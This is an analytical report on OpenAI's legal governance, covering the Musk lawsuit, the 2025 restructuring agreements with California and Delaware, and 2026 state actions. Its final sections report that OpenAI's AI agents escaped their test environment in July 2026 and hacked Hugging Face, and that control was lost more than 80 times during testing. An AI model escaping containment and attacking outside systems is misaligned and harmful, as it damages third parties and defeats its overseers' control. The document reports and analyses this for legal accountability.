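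OpenAI also argued that even a direct donor could not sue. The American Law Institute's 1959 restatement of trust law barred settlors (the people who create trusts) from enforcing charitable trusts, but the 2012 version allows them to. OpenAI replied that California had never adopted the change. Gonzalez Rogers held that California courts treat the restatement as a guide to their own law and routinely follow the newer version. She added that Musk had a "special interest" anyway, because he had kept the right to advise on his gifts and had some evidence that he had attached conditions to them.

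This reasoning is somewhat circular, because Musk was a settlor only if he had created a trust, which was the main point in dispute. If his payments were ordinary gifts, he would also lose much of his standing. The circularity may be unavoidable before a trial, but it means the ruling helps donors in general less than it appears to.

The judge also had to decide which state's law applied. OpenAI argued that section 5142, California's list of who may sue, did not cover a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. She disagreed because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, worked mainly there, and allegedly committed the breach there.

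The other main issue was whether the gifts had a specific enough purpose. Under the restatement, a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a particular purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI said Musk had only supported its general mission. Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor's purpose can overlap with what the charity already does, just as a research hospital can hold money in trust for medical research. Whether Musk had attached his two terms was a question for trial.

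Gonzalez Rogers dismissed two claims against Microsoft but kept the one for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had written in 2018 that he could not imagine OpenAI's big donors had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Two fraud claims against OpenAI also survived the ruling but did not go to the jury.

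### Too late

Shortly before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers separated liability from remedies and limited the jury to an advisory role, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. The jury would recommend a verdict on liability, and she would make the decision.

The nine jurors heard three weeks of evidence, and on May 18 they took less than two hours to find for the defendants. They did not go past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers was already hearing evidence on remedies without them, and Musk's damages expert had been testifying for an hour when the clerk interrupted to announce the verdict.

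The trust claim had a three-year time limit. Musk sued on August 5, 2024, so he was too late if he had known of the conduct before August 5, 2021. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jury found he had. The limit for unjust enrichment was shorter, at two years under the January ruling. The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason.

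The table lists the main events on which the two sides based their timelines, mostly as the January ruling records them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk began to suspect that his co-founders were tricking him, by his own testimony |
| August 2018 | Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary, and he did not reply |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announced the subsidiary, and Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it |
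| July 2019 | Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| August 5, 2021 | Cut-off date |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion |

Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and kept the important details from him. In March 2019 Altman had told him that the subsidiary's investors "should never expect a profit". There was no evidence that Altman had told him how high the cap on returns was or mentioned that nearly all the nonprofit's assets had moved. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know about it, until the 2023 deal removed the cap.

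This was a reasonable argument, and it had twice persuaded Gonzalez Rogers to leave the question to the jury. Its weakness was Musk's public comment in September 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, a charity he had funded. He had good reason then to find out how, and if the limitations period started at that point, he still had until September 2023 to sue. The argument also fitted badly with his best evidence of broken promises, which came from 2017 to 2019. The more he relied on that evidence, the harder it was to explain why he had waited until 2024 to sue.

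Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted the jury's finding. She said there was substantial evidence for it and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Goldman.

Both sides then claimed more than the verdict established. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". But The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that the verdict form shows the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Musk wrote that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and that the only question was when. The court made no such finding. Savitt had a stronger argument for rejecting the word "technical", since time limits exist partly to stop people from saving up a claim until it is useful. He accused Musk of doing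 this to harm a competitor of xAI, which Musk had started in 2023.

### The undecided merits

If the jury had gone on, Musk would first have had to prove that a trust existed. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his gifts had no conditions. The open-source condition looks weak, because OpenAI's certificate promised only to "seek to open source technology" when applicable. If Musk had wanted a stricter condition, he could have put it in writing.

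The condition about remaining a nonprofit has better support. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop paying and demanded a commitment. Altman gave him one, and Musk then paid for the offices for three more years. However, Musk had given most of the $38 million before Altman made that commitment. A condition that Musk first set out clearly in 2017 would not obviously apply to money OpenAI received in 2016.

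Because of the limits on who can sue, Musk needed to show that his own gifts had created a trust. If the rule in *Queen of Angels* covers OpenAI, the attorney general would not need Musk's emails, because that rule ties all of a charity's assets to its stated purposes.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that OpenAI had breached a trust, comparing the company to a museum whose gift shop takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. The nonprofit had handed its staff and technology to a business from which Microsoft could receive tens of billions of dollars. Documents from 2022 show that OpenAI considered removing the nonprofit from formal control to reduce the legal risk of benefiting private parties.

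OpenAI answered that it had spent Musk's money "exactly as intended and in service of the mission", and that it needed outside capital to compete with Google DeepMind. The nonprofit still exists and owns about a quarter of a business that the Daily Journal valued at $800 billion. That would make its stake worth roughly $200 billion, more than donors would ever have given it. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, and that he stopped funding it when they refused.

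The value of the stake is a good answer to the charge that the charity lost its assets, but not to the charge that it changed its purpose, as *Queen of Angels* shows. However, the charity in that case was going to stop running its hospital altogether, while OpenAI still develops AI, and a charity may own a business. The harder questions would have been whether the nonprofit really controlled the business and whether the founders had used it to enrich themselves. Brockman's notes, in which he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, would have hurt OpenAI on the second question.

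Musk would also have had trouble justifying the amount. His expert, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he gave. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by the end of 2024, and OpenAI's staff had built the products, though early money can matter far more than its size suggests. Gonzalez Rogers would have decided the remedy herself, and no ruling shows how much of this estimate she would have accepted.

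### The appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, and his lawyers were preparing to do so in late May, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). It is not clear from public reports whether he has filed the appeal, and no decision on it had been reported by early December 2026. xAI filed an appeal in July in a separate lawsuit over trade secrets (*xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, MLex, 2026).

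Part of the original case may also continue. Musk's side still had antitrust, unfair-competition and false-advertising claims in the second phase, and OpenAI had counterclaims. Federal appeals courts usually wait until the trial judge has decided every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them, so the remaining claims could delay an appeals ruling on the trust claim. In a separate case, Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolize the market for AI chatbots. A Texas jury will hear that case in March 2027, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

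An appeal over the May verdict would be difficult. When Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a trial court's findings of fact. His stronger argument would be that Gonzalez Rogers applied the wrong legal test, for example by starting the limitations period before the breach was complete. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* also predicts that the appeal will be limited to a narrow legal question, such as when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would probably get a new trial, not a ruling that OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

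### What later plaintiffs can use

A later plaintiff could cite the rulings on standing to argue that a donor who attached conditions to a gift may sue in California, even if the gift went through a donor-advised fund, and that California's list of who may sue applies to a Delaware nonprofit based in the state. But one trial judge's rulings do not bind other judges, and California's own courts have the final say on California law. On appeal, OpenAI could also defend its victory by arguing that Musk never had standing.

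The decisions do not help people who never donated to OpenAI establish standing, such as a ChatGPT user, a worker whose job ChatGPT replaced, or a researcher worried about its safety.

Like Musk, other early donors to OpenAI would have trouble showing that they sued in time. Most have no emails in which Altman answers their demands, and the creation of the for-profit subsidiary has been public since March 2019. A donor could perhaps sue over a more recent act, such as the October 2025 restructuring, but would have to show that it was a new breach rather than the latest stage of an old one.

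California's attorney general has longer to sue. If the breach was the transfer of the nonprofit's staff and technology in 2019, his ten-year limit would run until 2029. However, he has agreed, with conditions, not to oppose the 2025 restructuring.

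## The OpenAI agreements of 2025 and the state actions of 2026

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a restructuring plan that led to the conditions set by California and Delaware. At that time, a nonprofit controlled the business, and the for-profit's operating agreement put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit", according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. Under the plan, a new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and hire staff for charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science.

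*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, the group behind the open letter against the plan, adds that OpenAI had not committed to giving the new company the nonprofit's mission. That seems too strong, because OpenAI said in its December announcement, quoted in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*, that the PBC would have "the OpenAI mission as its public benefit interest". But the mission would have carried less weight than before, because the PBC's directors would have had to balance it against shareholders' financial interests instead of putting it first.

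### What the critics and OpenAI told the states

Reuters reported the outline of the plan in September 2024 (The Markup, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review on October 9 and later hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to analyze the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own investigation in coordination with Jennings's office.

The critics agreed that the plan was unlawful but asked for different remedies. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to take OpenAI to court. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* asked him to halt the restructuring, account for the full value of the charitable assets, and move them to one or more independent nonprofits. Not For Private Gain instead asked both attorneys general to keep the existing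 nonprofit in control.

The petitioners' remedy resembles the one in the Blue Cross of California case, where the money went to new foundations and the business continued separately. An independent charity with billions of dollars could do a great deal of good, but it would have no say over whether OpenAI released a dangerous model. Keeping the nonprofit in control would preserve its say in such decisions, but that would help little if its directors thought like the company's.

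OpenAI answered the petition on May 15, 2025, ten days after announcing that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) argued that donations could never have paid for the company's research. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released in 2018. OpenAI said that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its unusual structure, and that others had made their money conditional on a change. It also denied giving away charitable assets in 2019, saying the nonprofit had received a stake in the for-profit equal to their fair market value, based on an independent valuation.

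The letter makes a good case that OpenAI needed outside capital, but not that the nonprofit had to give up control to get it. According to the letter, the obstacle was that OpenAI could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". But a company can issue ordinary shares and still let a nonprofit choose its directors, as OpenAI Group now does.

The Delaware Department of Justice credits the change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI's letter also mentions talks with both offices before the board's decision. The attorneys general therefore seem to have won their largest concession without a lawsuit and before anyone signed an agreement.

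Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both attorneys general to also reject the revised plan, arguing that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

### What the restructuring changed

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The table follows Not For Private Gain's comparison, with the correction above about the mission.

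| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission or profit | Mission first | Directors balance the two | Mission first on safety and security; otherwise directors balance the two |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | About $30 billion, according to press reports | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
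| Control of AGI once built | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right |

The warrant entitles the OpenAI Foundation to more shares if the price of OpenAI Group's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better. Any large shareholding has some of this effect, but the warrant strengthens it because the Foundation would get no extra shares if the price rose only ninefold.

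The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, through a special class of shares, Class N. The Foundation can also remove directors, as can the shareholders by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

Shareholders' power to remove directors by a two-thirds vote is limited. If the Foundation's votes are proportional to its 26% stake, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their own shares to reach two-thirds without it. If sales of new stock cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, they would need about 78%. Because the Foundation would choose the replacement, shareholders who removed a director for caring too much about safety could not install one who cared only about profit.

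Robert Bartlett, a Stanford professor of law and business, told KPBS (2025) that it is unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee a PBC. At other companies, control with a minority stake often protects founders. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights in February 2025, when Elon Musk was trying to buy its assets. If the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, these rights would mostly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

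### California's memorandum

The California Attorney General's Office (2025) and OpenAI signed a 28-paragraph memorandum on October 27. The first 21 paragraphs contain nearly all of OpenAI's promises, some of which would be much easier to prove broken than others.

| Paragraph | What OpenAI promised | How to tell whether it complied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both headquarters stay in California, subject to the mission | Easy |
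| 2 | The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them | Read the company's certificate |
| 3 | Both organizations have the same mission | Compare the wording |
| 4 | OpenAI Group publishes the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles | Easy |
| 5 and 6 | The Foundation's directors owe duties to the mission and carry it out | Open to argument |
| 7 | OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval for a sale of the company, a new mission and some other steps | Check company records |
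| 8 | OpenAI Group's directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | Open to argument |
| 9 to 11 | The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation and can halt releases | Easy for its membership, hard for how it uses its power |
| 12 | OpenAI keeps taking measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others | Open to argument, since the paragraph names no measures |
| 13 | OpenAI Group gives the Foundation the technology and staff it reasonably needs, free | The Foundation's board decides any dispute |
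| 14 | A second Foundation director stays off OpenAI Group's board within a year | Count the directors |
| 15 | Most of OpenAI Group's directors are independent | OpenAI Group's board decides who is independent |
| 16 | OpenAI has strong governance and conflict-of-interest policies, and OpenAI Group has three committees of independent directors | Easy for the committees, harder for the policies |
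| 17 | OpenAI Group reports publicly on its progress toward the mission every year | Easy for publication, open to argument for content |
| 18 | Foundation directors meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter | Easy for the state, hard for the public |
| 19 and 20 | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice of certain changes and pays for the state's experts | Easy |
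| 21 | Directors on both boards take yearly training in their duties | Ask for the records |

The terms with dates and numbers give a court something definite to apply, as did the Kirby family foundation's certificate, which called for three members. They also go beyond what the law requires of an ordinary PBC, which need only report to its shareholders every two years.

But a promise that is easy to check may not achieve much. Paragraph 19 requires notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to that company's mission, a weakening of the Class N shares, or a move out of California, but it gives the attorney general no veto. If Bonta objected to a proposed sale, he would have three weeks to study it and, if necessary, ask a judge to stop it. Pennsylvania's attorney general got an injunction against the Hershey sale in less time, but that case concerned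 a trust's investment, not the structure of a company developing AGI.

The training in paragraph 21 also has an obvious weakness. It is meant to remind directors that they owe their duties to the mission rather than to private interests, but OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

Paragraph 4 could matter more than a promise to publish a document usually would, because the Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The memorandum describes the Charter as the principles OpenAI Group will use to carry out the mission. According to Not For Private Gain, a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called it "one of the key concessions", but the commitment is not in OpenAI Group's certificate, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.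 OpenAI could also argue that a rival was not close enough to AGI or careful enough for the commitment to apply.

The promises about California have little to do with benefiting humanity. Bonta represents Californians, and several of the memorandum's opening statements praise OpenAI's jobs and economic impact in the state. In the Hershey case, the attorney general put a town's jobs ahead of a school's investments. By contrast, paragraph 1 of the California memorandum lets the Foundation's board put the mission ahead of the headquarters promise.

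### When only the mission counts

Paragraph 8 changes the PBC's usual balancing duty. If delaying a risky model for six months would cost $5 billion, an ordinary PBC's board could weigh that loss against the danger, but OpenAI Group's directors may consider only whether a release would serve the mission.

Revenue could still influence the decision as a means to the mission. The Charter says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, and OpenAI told Bonta that its mission would suffer if richer companies overtook it. A director could honestly argue that a six-month delay would let a less careful company get ahead. A judge would have trouble distinguishing this argument from a simple wish for revenue unless the board's minutes or emails revealed that wish.

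It is also unclear which decisions count as "safety and security issues". The memorandum includes everything the Safety and Security Committee decides but does not list the subjects that must go to the committee. Releasing a model would surely count. Moving engineers from safety research to products or cutting the budget for monitoring might count. Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the paragraph does not expressly cover lobbying, where a company's commercial interests can also conflict with its mission.

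The Safety and Security Committee is the strongest part of the agreement. It is a committee of the Foundation's board, and its chair may not sit on OpenAI Group's board. The first chair under the agreement is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He may attend all of OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. The committee can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

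A small group of people at OpenAI can stop a release directly, a power that Anthropic's trustees lack. In that role, the group's members owe no duty to shareholders.

It is unclear whether they would do so. The memorandum defines the committee's authority partly by referring to a written consent from September 2024, which OpenAI had not made public when Not For Private Gain assessed the deal in November 2025. Not For Private Gain also doubts that part-time directors can oversee thousands of employees without a full-time staff, which the memorandum does not require the committee to have.

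### Delaware's terms and the means of enforcement

Delaware's attorney general issued a Statement of No Objection on the day of the restructuring. Its conditions are largely the same as California's, but its promise about separate directors is clearer. California's paragraph 14 refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" who will serve only on the Foundation's board. "Current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025 or anyone serving when the deadline arrived. Delaware requires that at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, stay off OpenAI Group's board.

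Delaware law governs the duties of both boards. Either attorney general could in principle accuse the Foundation's directors of breaching those duties if they kept someone at OpenAI Group who was undermining the mission, or accuse the Safety and Security Committee's members if they allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

Under paragraph 24 of the California memorandum, the San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes about the agreement, and both sides accept the court's authority. California therefore doesn't have to argue about whether its courts can hear a case over a Delaware nonprofit's promises. But the memorandum is an agreement, not a court order, so breaking it is not contempt of court. It also sets no fines and appoints no monitor. To enforce it, Bonta would have to sue, prove a breach and persuade a judge to order a remedy.

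Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts, and paragraph 28 of the memorandum states that he "reserves all rights and waives none". OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta said the concessions ensured that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritize safety. The memorandum makes those outcomes more likely but cannot ensure them, because it contains no penalties.

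### The first year

A year after the agreement, critics who had already lobbied Bonta published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades how well the company kept its promises. The card is advocacy rather than a neutral audit, and the text of the memorandum supports some of its criticisms better than others.

The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a director on September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before Delaware's deadline. He does not sit on OpenAI Group's board, so he and Kolter are the two separate directors that Delaware required. The appointment also satisfies California's paragraph 14, unless "current" means someone who was a director in October 2025. The report card says OpenAI met the minimum requirement but suggests the appointment was a publicity move.

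Christiano's background also fits the 2025 request in Not For Private Gain for a new, independent director with expertise in the Foundation's safety role. He is much better placed to question a test result than a director from finance.

The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. They include two financial executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both in July 2026. The memorandum allows this, so the report card's objection is to the agreement itself. A director on both boards must sometimes decide, as a guardian of the mission, whether to remove a fellow member of the company's board. According to LAist, OpenAI did not respond in October 2025 when the news organization CalMatters asked for details of any safeguards for the Foundation's independence.

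The report card also alleges a "pattern of self-dealing". About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company. The card reports that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and a director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in Cerebras. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, an energy company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners.

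These interests do not prove a breach. The memorandum requires policies on conflicts of interest but does not ban deals in which directors have a stake, and under Delaware law such a deal can be valid if it is fair. Judging whether there was a breach would require knowing who approved the Cerebras contract, what they knew about their colleagues' shares, and whether OpenAI paid a reasonable price.

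The allegations are more troubling under paragraph 15. In its May 2025 letter, OpenAI listed D'Angelo and Taylor as independent directors. The memorandum defines an independent director as someone with no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment, but it lets OpenAI Group's board decide who qualifies. Bonta would therefore find it hard to prove a breach, even if he thought a director's shares in a supplier obviously compromised the director's independence.

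In its letter, OpenAI cited a strengthened conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline, both adopted after the board tried to fire Altman in 2023. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of critics, still asked Bonta to investigate the Cerebras contract, Russell reported for The Sacramento Bee. A coalition letter described by the Economic Security Project also asked him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and to check whether the Foundation had kept its commitments.

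OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax forms, and the card claims that it "quietly dropped" safety from its mission during the restructuring. But paragraph 3 protects the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, not the summary in the tax forms, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including AGI's "safe development and distribution". The shorter tax statement therefore doesn't breach paragraph 3, though it is fair evidence of what OpenAI chose to emphasize. OpenAI says the new wording serves the same goal.

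The memorandum does not require the Foundation to staff and resource the Safety and Security Committee properly, although the card says it does. Not For Private Gain had recommended proper staffing and resources as a sign of good faith. The card also says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but elsewhere it spreads the four closures over roughly two years, so some must have come before the restructuring. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to keep any particular team.

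Based on the evidence in the card, OpenAI met the requirement easiest to check, and the critics' stronger complaints concern matters the memorandum leaves to OpenAI's own boards. Bonta could have asked for more in 2025, such as a Foundation board with an independent majority, but he might have needed a lawsuit to get it.

### The states respond to the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

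Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office). Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight other states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits on October 14, and that many of their claims resemble earlier ones against the social media company Meta. The same day, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

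California sued on November 16. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and OpenAI Group but treats them together as "OpenAI". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and later admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

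In its complaint, California blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This is close to the objection that OpenAI puts growth ahead of its mission, which would be weak on its own under charity law. But California relies on two laws that apply to any business, and does not claim that OpenAI breached its mission or the 2025 memorandum.

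The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. California argues that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models, and that developing such capable models without adequate safeguards was unfair in itself. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms the public. According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), which summarizes the whole complaint, California argues that the agents' intrusions obstructed people's use of their property and that OpenAI's practices endanger anyone with an internet-connected device.

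According to Vinyas, the other states' suits mostly discuss the incidents as a deception of ChatGPT's users, while California's suit also treats the owners of the hacked systems and the general public as victims. California asks the court to stop the practices, make OpenAI remedy the danger and give up the profits, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. Vinyas finds the requested order rather vague, whereas some other states want a halt to new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards.

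California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. The alleged conduct is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the regular meetings under paragraph 18, which were meant to give the state "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. The paragraph requires people to attend and work on an agenda but does not give the state a right to inspect internal records.

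OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, created a system for identifying agents that act against its instructions, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Other labs' problems would not excuse a false statement about OpenAI's own testing, but they could matter more to the unfairness claim if OpenAI can show that its precautions were normal for the industry.

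### Why a state might not sue over the mission

California had an agreement about OpenAI's mission and safety, and the memorandum sends disputes to the court where Bonta sued. We can only infer his likely reasons for relying on other law.

Proof is probably the main one. A claim for breach of the mission would require proof that the Foundation's directors had failed in their duties, and the directors could reply that they had made an informed judgment about how to develop AGI. The business judgment rule, which protects such judgments, does not protect a company that misleads the public. California can compare what OpenAI said about its testing with what its staff did, without deciding what benefits humanity. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint compares OpenAI's monitoring with its published Preparedness Framework, which called for continuous monitoring.

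The memorandum is also hard to apply to the incident. The Safety and Security Committee oversees model development, but its clearest power is to halt releases, and these agents escaped during testing. If OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, the committee could not have stopped it at the time. California could still argue that the committee should have insisted on better monitoring beforehand. To prove that, the state would need to know what the committee's members heard and did, and the state says OpenAI has withheld much of what it requested.

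The available remedies support the same conclusion. The memorandum sets no penalties. A charity suit normally returns money to the charity, but here the charity lost nothing obvious, and the people harmed were outside OpenAI. Any penalty the Foundation pays will also come out of assets that Bonta is supposed to protect for the public. A judge could avoid this problem by making OpenAI Group pay instead, though that would slightly reduce the value of the Foundation's shares.

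Bonta may also have had other cases in mind. Florida, which has no agreement with OpenAI about its mission, had already sued under its consumer-protection law in June 2026 and named the Foundation too, as the Florida Attorney General's Office complaint shows. Arguments that succeed in one state can help another. A suit over the memorandum would be the first of its kind, and people would ask whether Bonta had negotiated strong enough terms.

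The drawback of his choice is that a win would not necessarily change who controls OpenAI. A judge could order better containment and monitoring, but the nine shared directors would keep their seats. The suit may also be slow, and Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubted that it would move fast enough to have any effect unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction.

Suing under ordinary law does not prevent a later claim about the mission. Paragraph 23 reserves both sides' rights in other litigation, and California's attorney general has ten years to sue over a charitable trust. If the Safety and Security Committee's minutes are disclosed in this case and show that members ignored warnings, Bonta or a successor could still accuse the Foundation's directors of breaching their duties.
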